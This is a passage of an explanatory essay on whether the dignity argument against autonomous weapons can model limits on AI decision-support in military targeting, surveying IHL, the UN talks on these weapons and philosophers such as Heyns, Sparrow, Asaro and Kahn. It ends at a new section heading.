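# The dignity case against autonomous weapons as a model for limits on AI in military targeting

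## What is an autonomous weapon, and how does it differ from other AI used in targeting?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some philosophers, lawyers and governments object to such weapons on the basis of the dignity argument, which holds that leaving the decision to kill a person to a machine violates human dignity, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Armed forces also use AI decision-support systems, which gather data and suggest targets or strikes while a person formally makes the decision. Whether the dignity argument can serve as a model for limiting decision-support systems too depends partly on what each kind of system does, and at what point in an attack.

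The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how an autonomous weapon system works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised description such as the infrared signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly who or what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon can work this way without AI, as a landmine does.

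Definitions of an AWS vary. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines an AWS in almost the same words but does not apply to mines. The draft text from the UN talks has its own characterisation of a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what the term means.

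### Autonomous weapons already in use

Most existing autonomous weapons are defensive. Close-in weapon systems are guns, usually on ships, that shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems do a similar job for vehicles. Some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle over an area until they find a target, can also work without further human input. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

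The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, but explicitly excluded selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version keeps a lighter review for supervised defence against "materiel" targets (equipment). It does not forbid autonomous weapons aimed at people, but they need approval from three senior officials before formal development and further approval before fielding.

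Mines are the main exception to this cautious pattern. Armies have laid them with far fewer restrictions, and a soldier or a child can set one off by stepping on it. For this reason, a large majority of states banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997.

The caution may not last. The ICRC points to growing military investment in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets. The Pentagon is also reorganising around the technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the new command.

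### The targeting cycle

An attack is the end of a process, and software can be used at any point in it. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) lists six steps for targets that emerge during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Identification happens in the "fix" step and approval in the "target" step. In plainer terms, a military force has to find, identify, select and approve a target, attack it, and assess the result.

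To find a target, sensors or troops on the ground detect something that might be worth attacking. Software can search far more video or phone data than analysts can and flag what looks unusual. Staff then identify the target by turning more sensors on it, pinpointing its location and working out who or what it is. A program might label it, for example, as a "truck" or "armed man" for an analyst to check. An AWS identifies a target solely by matching what its sensors detect to the target profile.

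Selection means deciding which target should be attacked. Software can rank candidate targets or nominate new ones. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes one reported method, in which a system marks a person as a potential target because their pattern of daily behaviour correlates with that of existing suspects.

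Approval is the step that involves the most law. Under US doctrine, staff confirm that the target meets the commander's objectives, check it against the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, and choose a weapon. Software can help estimate the harm or choose the weapon, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot for picking munitions. With an AWS, the commander approves a class of targets when activating the weapon, and no one separately approves each particular target.

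Engaging a target means passing on the order and striking, and software can time the shot or guide the missile. Staff then assess the damage, perhaps with a program that compares images from before and after the strike, and decide whether to attack again.

Militaries can shorten these steps without AI. The doctrine allows a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons to go from finding a target to engaging it with a much shorter approval process. Hasty approval of strikes is therefore an older problem than AI, though AI may make it worse.

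Blanchard and Bruun use a broader cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the result. They place autonomous weapons only in mission execution, whereas decision-support systems can work across the cycle. The difference matters because a decision to use force often begins long before anyone fires, for instance when a name goes on a list. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that decision-support systems have nonetheless received little attention compared with autonomous weapons.

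### One strike under three arrangements

To see the differences, suppose a brigade has come under mortar fire from a valley for a week. At dusk a man walks along a track there with a long object on his shoulder. He may be a fighter with a mortar tube or a farmer with a pipe. The brigade kills him with a small guided explosive.

Suppose the brigade uses an autonomous weapon. At five o'clock the commander launches a loitering munition to patrol four square kilometres for two hours. Its target profile is a person-sized heat source with a long object, close to one of the places from which the mortars fired. The commander judges that anyone matching this profile will probably be a fighter. At ten past six the man matches it, and the munition dives. Nobody in the brigade has considered him as an individual or knows that he exists.

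In a supervised version, the munition and the profile are the same, but an operator watches a video feed. When the readings match, her screen shows the man and a twenty-second countdown, during which she can cancel the strike. If she does nothing, the munition kills him. The Department of Defense classes such a system as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon because it needs no further input to strike. The value of her supervision depends on whether she has enough time, a clear enough picture and the authority to act on a doubt.

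With a decision-support system, no munition is waiting overhead, so the man lives if nobody acts. During the week, a program has compared phone locations, drone footage and movements in the valley with those of known mortar crews. It ranks the man fourth on a list of suspects and gives his position. An analyst reads the entry, the commander approves a strike, and a drone crew carries it out. But the commander knows the man mainly through data the program selected, and may have spent an hour or only ten seconds on the decision.

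Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct, since a false identification leads straight to an attack unless something prevents it. With decision support the risk is indirect, because a person must first accept the false information and then act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that person's review a weaker safeguard.

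Under the American directive, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" only if it engages individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Similarly, "the man on the track" is a selected target, while "anyone with a long object near the firing points" is a class, and a weapon that chooses targets within that class is autonomous.

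Some systems are autonomous weapons in one mode but not in another. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification can depend as much on the settings and the orders as on the machine. *Last mile targeting*, in which software takes over when a drone has only limited autonomy or loses contact with its operator, is also hard to classify. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats it separately from target nomination. If a person had already chosen the man on the track and the drone only stayed locked on to him, the ICRC would not call it an AWS.

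### The rules that govern an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the technology. Its duties fall on people, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Four IHL protections are relevant to the man in the valley.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about the man, the brigade must weigh the evidence, and under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions he is presumed to be a civilian.

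*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the man is a fighter but is passing a crowded house, the brigade has to weigh the expected harm to the people inside.

*Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target and minimize civilian harm. The duty continues after the order is given, so once the long object turns out to be a pipe, the brigade must call off the strike if it can.

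The law also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because of surrender, wounds or sickness. A soldier who is a lawful target can gain this protection within seconds, and from then on nobody may attack him.

An autonomous weapon makes it harder to judge whether a strike is lawful, because the commander has to decide in advance. In the ICRC's view, whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period of its use, will be lawful. This is easier when the target is a warship, which remains a military objective, than when it is a person. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, which to a sensor may look much like a soldier preparing to shoulder a weapon and fire. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against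 people without a significant risk of legal violations.

This legal argument concerns what a commander can know, so better sensors might weaken it, but they would not weaken the dignity argument. Supporters of the dignity argument often connect it to the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers the case.

### Arguments from results and arguments from duty

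The dignity argument is deontological, meaning it holds that an act is wrong in itself, or breaches a duty or a right, whatever its overall results. A consequentialist argument instead judges an act by its results.

Suppose that trials showed the loitering munition mistaking farmers for fighters half as often as the brigade's officers do. A consequentialist would then have a strong reason to use it. There might also be consequentialist reasons against using it, such as the danger that criminals obtain the weapon or that cheap strikes prolong the war, but these are predictions that evidence could overturn. Someone who accepts the dignity argument can grant the trial results and still object, because no person decided that this man should die. Improving the technology would not answer that objection. But holding to it could mean accepting more dead farmers, and much of the philosophical dispute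 is about whether anything could justify that.

Campaigners rarely rely on only one kind of argument. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 appeal to governments, lists humanitarian risks, legal challenges and an ethical dilemma. Greater harm to civilians is a consequentialist concern, while the ethical dilemma, described as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", is closer to a deontological one. A government can support a ban without accepting all of these arguments, so its support does not show that it accepts the dignity argument.

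### The CCW and its consensus rule

Governments have held much of this debate within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and the members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The CCW has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and takes decisions by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. At the November 2026 conference, for example, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left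 open (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

### Three meanings of "precedent"

People who call the case against autonomous weapons a precedent for other military AI may mean any of three things. One is that a moral principle carries over. If killing the man in the valley because he matched a profile wrongs him, then killing him because an officer approved the fourth name on a list with little scrutiny may also wrong him. Whether it does depends on what the wrong is and whether a hurried human approval removes it.

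The case against autonomous weapons could also provide a legal rule that carries over to other AI used in targeting. If existing law already requires human judgement in an attack, that requirement might bind a commander who relies on targeting software as well as one who launches an autonomous weapon. To establish this, a lawyer needs a treaty or custom that states have accepted and an interpretation that covers the new case, however strong the moral argument is.

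The last is a treaty method that states can copy. The ICRC favours a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before the weapon came into wide use. Negotiators could use a two-tier structure or an early ban for decision-support systems even if they think the dignity argument is confused. They could also accept the argument but find the method useless, because a ban on a type of weapon is hard to apply to software that also sorts intelligence and plans supplies.

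## Is a person wronged by being killed on a machine's decision?

The dignity argument has to succeed against autonomous weapons before anyone extends it to other military AI. If the brigade's loitering munition was as accurate as its officers, and the man in the valley was a fighter they could lawfully kill, did the brigade still wrong him by leaving the decision to the munition?

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, put this question to governments in 2013 as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) covered practical dangers such as arms races and hacking. But its central question, according to a synopsis by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), was whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if the targets are enemy fighters. Heyns wrote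 that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans because they "lack morality and mortality" (quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013).

In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every human being has dignity, a worth that does not depend on rank, usefulness or conduct. Enemy fighters have it too.
2. Even where killing is lawful, it wrongs a person to kill them in a way that treats them as if they had no such worth.
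3. Leaving the decision to kill a person to a machine treats them as if they had no such worth.
4. Therefore, whoever leaves that decision to a machine wrongs the person it kills, however accurate the machine is.

Heyns defended a similar view in articles published in 2016 and 2017. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn did so in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), as did Ulgen in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016).

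The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics mostly attack the claim that a machine's decision treats its victim as worthless. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that supporters need an independent reason for this claim. Pop (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Threat to Human Dignity?*, finds no satisfactory account of how these weapons violate dignity, and complains that people use the word "dignity" to stir emotion or stop a conversation. That complaint is fair for much campaign material, but philosophers do offer at least four reasons: that the weapon treats its target as a mere object, that the target cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity, that a machine cannot grasp what a life is worth, and that using such a weapon expresses contempt.

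### What dignity protects

Most supporters take their idea of dignity from Immanuel Kant, who held that human beings have a worth beyond any price because they can govern their actions by moral principles. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that nobody can take this worth away. To "violate" it can only mean to treat someone as if they did not have it.

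The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that writers have inflated the word. In a 2016 chapter, which Sharkey (2019) summarises in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, he objects when people apply dignity to the human species, equate it with the whole of morality, or use it just to voice an emotional reaction. He would tie it to a short list of individual rights:

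- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt;
- to have a minimum of freedom of action and decision;
- to receive support in severe need;
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief of suffering;
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

By this standard, an autonomous weapon can violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of it, but so can a drone with a human pilot. Birnbacher argues that it is "a matter of indifference" to the victims whether the thing that kills them understands the value of life. He leaves soldiers out of his argument because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out.

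Both arguments are doubtful. Conscripts often cannot opt out, and Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, replies that if dignity is intrinsic worth, soldiers have as much of it as civilians. People can also be wronged without knowing it. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, gives the example of someone who never learns that their partner cheated on them. Lim, who rejects the dignity argument, makes a similar point with *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not realise that his whole life is a television programme. So even if the man in the valley never knew what happened to him, the brigade may have wronged him.

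### Treated as a mere object

Johnson and Axinn argue that anyone who programs a robot to kill people treats rational beings as mere objects. They compare the robot to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way. Heyns wrote that "death by algorithm" treats people like pests. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) calls the process "computational objectification", in which a system turns a person into something it can determine statistically and act on. The term fits what happened in the valley, where the munition registered only a warm shape with a long object.

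But a munition has no attitude towards anyone. If anyone treated the man as an object, it was the commander. The commander had reasons to think that people matching the profile were fighters, and would have known no more about the man if the brigade had shelled the track. Pop argues that any weapon that kills people against their will overrides their capacity to choose, whether it is a missile, a drone or a rifle. Ulgen argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons because their users face no physical risk while their targets do. This argument has the same difficulty, because it applies equally to remote-controlled drones, whose pilots are just as safe.

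Koch (2024), though sympathetic to the dignity case, warns in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* that anyone who objects to reducing people to data points must, to be consistent, also object to other military systems that do the same. Armies that already use those systems successfully are unlikely to accept that objection. The mere-object version of the argument therefore describes a real way of treating people but doesn't show why that treatment is worse when a machine does it.

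### No one to appeal to

Heyns also objected that the victim of an autonomous weapon has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. A soldier who met the man on the track might have seen his face, heard him plead and held fire. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in the online journal The Strategy Bridge, adds that people can feel mercy, and so may choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible.

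Haiden replies that engineers could program a machine to stop attacking once people throw down their arms. Surrendering to it might even be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who sometimes torture or kill their prisoners. Such programming would deal with surrender if the machine could recognise it, but the ICRC's example of the soldier with raised hands suggests this is difficult. It would not replace mercy, because a weapon that stops only when the law requires it will never spare a lawful target.

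It is hard to see, however, why anyone in a war has a right to the chance of mercy. A gunner fifteen kilometres away cannot hear a plea either. The objection seems persuasive only at close range, where the machine has replaced a soldier who might have shown mercy. Even there, one would have to weigh the soldiers who show mercy against those who kill people they should have spared.

### A machine that cannot grasp what a life is worth

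In 2016 Heyns wrote that a machine "cannot fathom the significance of using force against a human being". Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, makes the same argument. Johnson and Axinn add that robots have no real notion of sacrifice and do not realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person.

Haiden thinks the real issue is consciousness. A sophisticated machine might give great weight to human life, risk its own destruction to avoid killing, and hold fire more often than a frightened soldier would, but it would not experience what it was doing. Koch argues that anyone who kills a person should at least be aware that they are killing a human being. To a machine without consciousness, he argues, killing someone is no different from moving a pile of stones. He admits that this argument rests on intuition and "probably stands on shaky ground".

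Lim doubts that soldiers themselves meet this standard. Few have time in battle to reflect on the gravity of each shot, and strong feelings can make matters worse. He cites a 2007 case in which an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. He also sees no convincing reason to think machines could never have emotions, so this version of the argument might depend on the state of technology after all.

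In his 2017 article, Heyns acknowledged that some humans lack the necessary understanding, but held that machines by their nature can never have it. This contrast has some merit, since an army can demand that its soldiers take killing seriously, and can blame them if they do not, while nobody can sensibly demand this of a munition. But the difference concerns what others can ask of the killer, so it supports a duty on people to exercise judgement more clearly than it supports a complaint by the person killed.

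### An expression of contempt

Sparrow's argument begins with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that people must treat one another as subjects in whatever they intentionally do to each other, even in war. A soldier who checks whether someone is a civilian, and holds fire because he is, treats him as a subject. An autonomous weapon appears to break this relationship between attacker and target, because nobody decides whether this particular person should die.

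Sparrow does not rest his case on this relationship alone. If the robot is not a moral agent, it may be only a tool, and the relationship is then between its victims and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom it will kill either. Sparrow therefore turns to what an army expresses by choosing this tool. The ethics of war allows soldiers to leave an enemy burned or bleeding to death but forbids them to mutilate his corpse. Since the dead man feels nothing, mutilation must be wrong because it expresses disrespect.

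Whether an act expresses disrespect depends partly on convention. Koch notes that shaving someone's hair is not usually degrading, but it was for women in France shortly after the Second World War. Sparrow believes people already have a shared understanding about killer robots. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, and concludes that most people think it treats the victims like vermin.

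Heyns made a different claim, that commanders who can kill at the press of a button may come to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls this speculative, and it is a prediction about consequences, which good training might prevent. Sparrow's claim does not depend on it, because an act can be insulting even if the person who does it feels no contempt.

The weak point is the evidence for the convention. People might be hostile to killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, or because of how films portray them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study covering nine countries, measures principled opposition with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. According to the paper, testing opposition based on outcomes would need other questions that vary factors such as performance, legality and civilian harm.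 Such questions would help show whether people still find the robots insulting once they believe the robots kill fewer civilians.

Conventions can also change. After twenty years of robots that spared civilians, people might come to think that sending soldiers was the callous choice. Haiden compares the use of autonomous weapons to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist might be insulted, or pleased that a widely read critic will help his career. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* argues that governments can accommodate people's attitudes without a comprehensive ban. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes his argument much weaker than critics of these weapons might prefer, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

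### Artillery, mines and hateful soldiers

The political scientist Michael Horowitz asked in 2016 why a quick death from a machine's bullet should be worse than death by fire or cruise missile. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, also finds that autonomous weapons offend dignity but are not unique in doing so. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, and is more persuaded by the argument that the machines cannot tell civilians from combatants.

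The best reply to the comparison with artillery is that the gunners' commander chooses a place and a time, whereas the brigade that launches a loitering munition lets its sensors determine who dies, where and when. People therefore give less attention to each death the munition causes. But this is a difference of degree, since a battery that shells a wide area for two hours may give its victims hardly more thought.

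A mine is a closer match for an autonomous weapon, since it kills whoever sets it off. The best reply for supporters of the dignity argument is to accept the comparison and say that mines are wrong for the same reason. Sparrow observes that the analogy may make people more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because of what they do to civilians. The dignity objection can be sound even if it applies to both weapons, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that AI has created a new kind of wrong.

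The case of the hateful soldier is harder to answer. Suppose a sniper despises the man's people and enjoys killing him. The sniper knows he is killing a human being, and his contempt is far more obvious than any a munition could convey. One can fairly reply that the hatred is his own failing, which the army can punish, whereas using autonomous weapons is the army's policy. But if the man was a lawful target, most people would condemn the sniper's hatred without concluding that the army should have let the man live. So killing with contempt may wrong the victim and still be permissible, all things considered.

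Baker (2018), in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, argues that armed forces will probably prefer weapons that they can switch between autonomous and remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders will usually be unable to tell which mode it was in, and so whether anyone violated the victim's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, just as a peeping Tom who never gets caught still invades his victim's privacy. But he finds this a strangely ethereal basis for regulating war, since the existing rules deal almost entirely with physical harm. The rule against mutilating corpses is an exception, and it shows that armies can accept a rule about respect, though violations of that rule are much easier to detect.

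### Five deaths or ten

Suppose now that the mortar crews have moved into a village with 200 civilians. The brigade can send soldiers, who would probably kill ten civilians in the fighting, or autonomous weapons, which would probably kill five. Either would stop the mortar attacks, and neither would target civilians on purpose. For a villager who does not know where the fighting will be, sending the machines instead of soldiers cuts the risk of death from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

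A consequentialist would use the machines unless their wider effects outweighed the five lives saved. That could happen if the machines made assaults so easy that the army launched three where it would otherwise have launched one, because fifteen civilians would then die instead of ten. The consequentialist would need to estimate how likely that is.

Under an absolute ban, the brigade must send the soldiers or leave the mortar crews alone. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First*, favour the dignity argument because better technology does not answer it. Haiden describes a legal parallel. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the armed forces could not shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists had seized to use as a weapon, even to save people on the ground, because the state would be using the passengers as a means. But in that case the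 state would have been killing people it could have left alone. In the village, civilians will die whichever way the brigade attacks, and five more will die if the ban makes it send soldiers.

Sparrow denies that it is enough for machines to do better than humans. He argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse himself by saying that others kill three. That is true of deliberate and negligent killing, but it does not settle a case where the deaths are accidental and the brigade has taken every precaution. Sparrow also dismisses the idea that villagers might consent to the machines, because people who must choose between two threats to their lives are not choosing freely. Their choice would not justify the attack, but if the attack is going ahead, it still seems a good reason to prefer the method they chose.

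On the third view, the duty not to leave killing to machines is weighty, but strong enough reasons can override it. Kahn (2022) defends a version of this view, which he calls "Weak Restrictionism", in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a vital point. If the only available soldiers are likely to attack civilians, and a highly advanced machine is not, Kahn thinks the officer may use the machine. If taking the point would also prevent large-scale atrocities, she must use it. He extends this to a case where disciplined soldiers are available but the machine distinguishes civilians even more reliably.

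Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that using the machine expresses contempt for the enemy fighters, and he classes this as a violation of "non-basic" dignity. Failing to protect civilians violates "basic" dignity, because it damages people's most fundamental ability to direct their own lives. Basic dignity takes priority, so dignity can require the use of an autonomous weapon.

Kahn admits that he states this ranking "rather dogmatically", and it may justify too much. Mutilating a corpse does not damage anyone's ability to direct their life either, yet the law forbids it even if it would frighten the enemy into retreat and save civilians. Still, five lives are a lot to give up for the way others die, and a duty that can be outweighed should probably give way here.

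The duty would still require the brigade to prove that the figures are reliable, and it might prevail if the machines were expected to kill nine civilians rather than five. It would also require the brigade to look for alternatives. Sharkey points out that commanders could use the information from a machine's sensors without letting the machine decide. If soldiers with that information would kill six civilians, respecting the duty would mean one additional death instead of five.

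### What the surviving version forbids

Of the four versions, the one about contempt is the strongest. It explains how someone can suffer a wrong without feeling it, and the rule on corpses gives it a precedent in the law of war. The other three apply equally to long-range weapons or concern the killer's duties more than the victim. But the contempt version depends on a convention for which there is little evidence, and the cases of the hateful soldier and the village both suggest that contempt does not always decide the matter. It supports a strong presumption against leaving the decision to kill to a machine.

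That presumption applies most clearly to anti-personnel autonomous weapons, such as the munition that killed the man in the valley. It does not cover every autonomous weapon. Using a gun to shoot down an incoming missile, for example, does not treat anyone like vermin. Ulgen likewise confines her argument to lethal attacks on humans, and the hostility Sparrow cites is toward robots that kill people.

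Crewed vehicles are the difficult case. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that even high explosives may count as non-lethal if an army directs them only at objects, not at personnel or "manned platforms". A tank is an object, but an autonomous weapon that destroys one will usually kill the people inside, and no one will have decided on their deaths either. A supporter of the dignity argument could extend the presumption to crewed tanks, ships and aircraft, which would affect some air defences already in service. Or they could say that the insult lies in hunting people by a profile of the human body, whereas a tank's crew die because they are in a tank. The second answer fits the comparison with vermin better, but the distinction might matter little to the crew.

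A presumption is also not a ban, even for anti-personnel weapons, because it allows exceptions like the village. To justify a ban, supporters need a further premise, for example that armies cannot be trusted to judge their own exceptions. Armies would have a strong incentive to report that their machines kill five where soldiers would kill ten, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

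## Must a human being judge each killing?

The brigade may have failed in a duty of its own even if the man in the valley has no special complaint about dying by a munition rather than a rifle. On this view, people may take a life only after one of them has considered whether to do so, and they cannot hand that decision to a machine. Heyns wrote in 2016 that "a human being should decide afresh" whether to use force each time it is in question. He thought killing would otherwise become a mechanical process.

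### A duty in the structure of the law

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban, complained in 2012 that people either accept this principle or they don't. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replies in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the law of war already contains it.

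He begins with how soldiers apply the rules. The ICRC's guidance sets three tests for whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting and has therefore lost protection. The act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, cause it directly, and be intended to support one side against the other. Suppose the man on the track was a villager who had found a mortar tube in his field and was carrying it away from his children. On the munition's sensors he would look exactly like a fighter, but he would not be acting for either side. Someone has to work out what he is doing and why to tell the difference.

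Asaro infers that the law requires combatants to deliberate about the lives their actions may take, not only to sort targets correctly. He compares this duty to due process, which he understands as the right to question whether a rule fits the case at hand and to appeal to human reason. In his view, a court that replaced its judges with a program would deny people that right, even if the program made fewer errors. He reasons similarly about military authority. An officer can delegate a decision to a subordinate, who then bears responsibility for it, but nobody can delegate it to a machine, because a machine cannot bear responsibility. Asaro concludes that people must determine whether lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case".

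He thinks the person who decides must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. He does not think a human presence is enough, because someone who sits in front of a stream of targets and presses a button may be no better than an automaton.

The comparison with due process is weak in war. A court hears a defendant before punishing him for something he did, but an army may kill a sleeping enemy soldier who has done nothing, and owes him no hearing. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, also disputes Asaro's picture of the rules. He argues that IHL mostly follows a "machine logic", sorting people by what others can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, and not by what they intend. Soldiers can follow the rules because the rules are this simple. Telling a tank from a pickup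 truck is the same task for a person and a machine, and people often get it wrong. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further. He thinks that because engineers can build machines without human biases, respect for the rule of law requires people to automate its enforcement as far as possible, including in war.

Yet Heller accepts that some cases of direct participation need human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. Asaro relies on cases like these, so part of their dispute is about how common they are. Asaro's argument is strongest where an army fights people without uniforms, as in the valley, and much weaker for warships and radars. If a program could one day tell the villager from the fighter, Asaro would have only the comparison with due process and the point about delegation left.

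### The commander has already judged

The point about delegation assumes that the machine makes a decision. Heller (2023) denies this in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people have given it. When it kills, the humans who determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack have made the decision to kill.

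Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, separates the human "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of which one to attack. He sees nothing special about the micro-choice. When a mortar crew fires towards enemy positions, nobody can say why one soldier died and his neighbour did not, except that the first was in the wrong place.

The commander in the valley certainly made a judgment. Heyns (2017) accepted that humans remain in the "wider decision-making loop", but held that the computer determines the target and the moment of the strike. The mortar crew might have left and the farmers come home in the seventy minutes between the launch and the strike. Much less can change while a shell is in the air, though a munition that searched one field for two minutes would hardly differ from a shell.

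Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons remove the possibility of refusal, because they will carry out their programming. A soldier ordered to kill can still refuse, and soldiers have often declined to engage the enemy. MacIntosh defends such weapons but describes the same worry, that the moment before the weapon takes effect is the last chance to reconsider.

Leveringhaus thinks that sparing an enemy soldier can be desirable even when killing him is permissible, though he doesn't claim that enemy soldiers have a right to the chance of being spared. He therefore thinks that replacing the human soldier who could spare them involves a loss, but that saving enough lives could outweigh it. He also admits that modern armies have already given up much of what he wants to protect. NATO pilots over Kosovo released their bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates that others had given them, and an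 operator who supervises an autonomous weapon may have almost no real opportunity to override it.

### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections to autonomous weapons that do not depend on the law. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong. The second is that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it always reaches the right answer, because acting for a reason seems to require mental states such as beliefs and desires, which a machine lacks.

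Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a racist soldier, much like the hateful sniper, and to a sociopath who kills only lawful targets. Most people would feel uneasy about sending either to war. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons is like a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths.

Ordinary soldiers, however, often kill because they are afraid, or because training has made firing a habit. If killing were permissible only when done for the right reasons, much lawful killing would be wrong. A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so if most soldiers had evil motives, the objection would count in favour of the machines. Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later acknowledged this problem. The 2015 article presents its objection as a strong reason against using the weapons, not as an absolute prohibition, and that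 reason could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### What combatants owe each other

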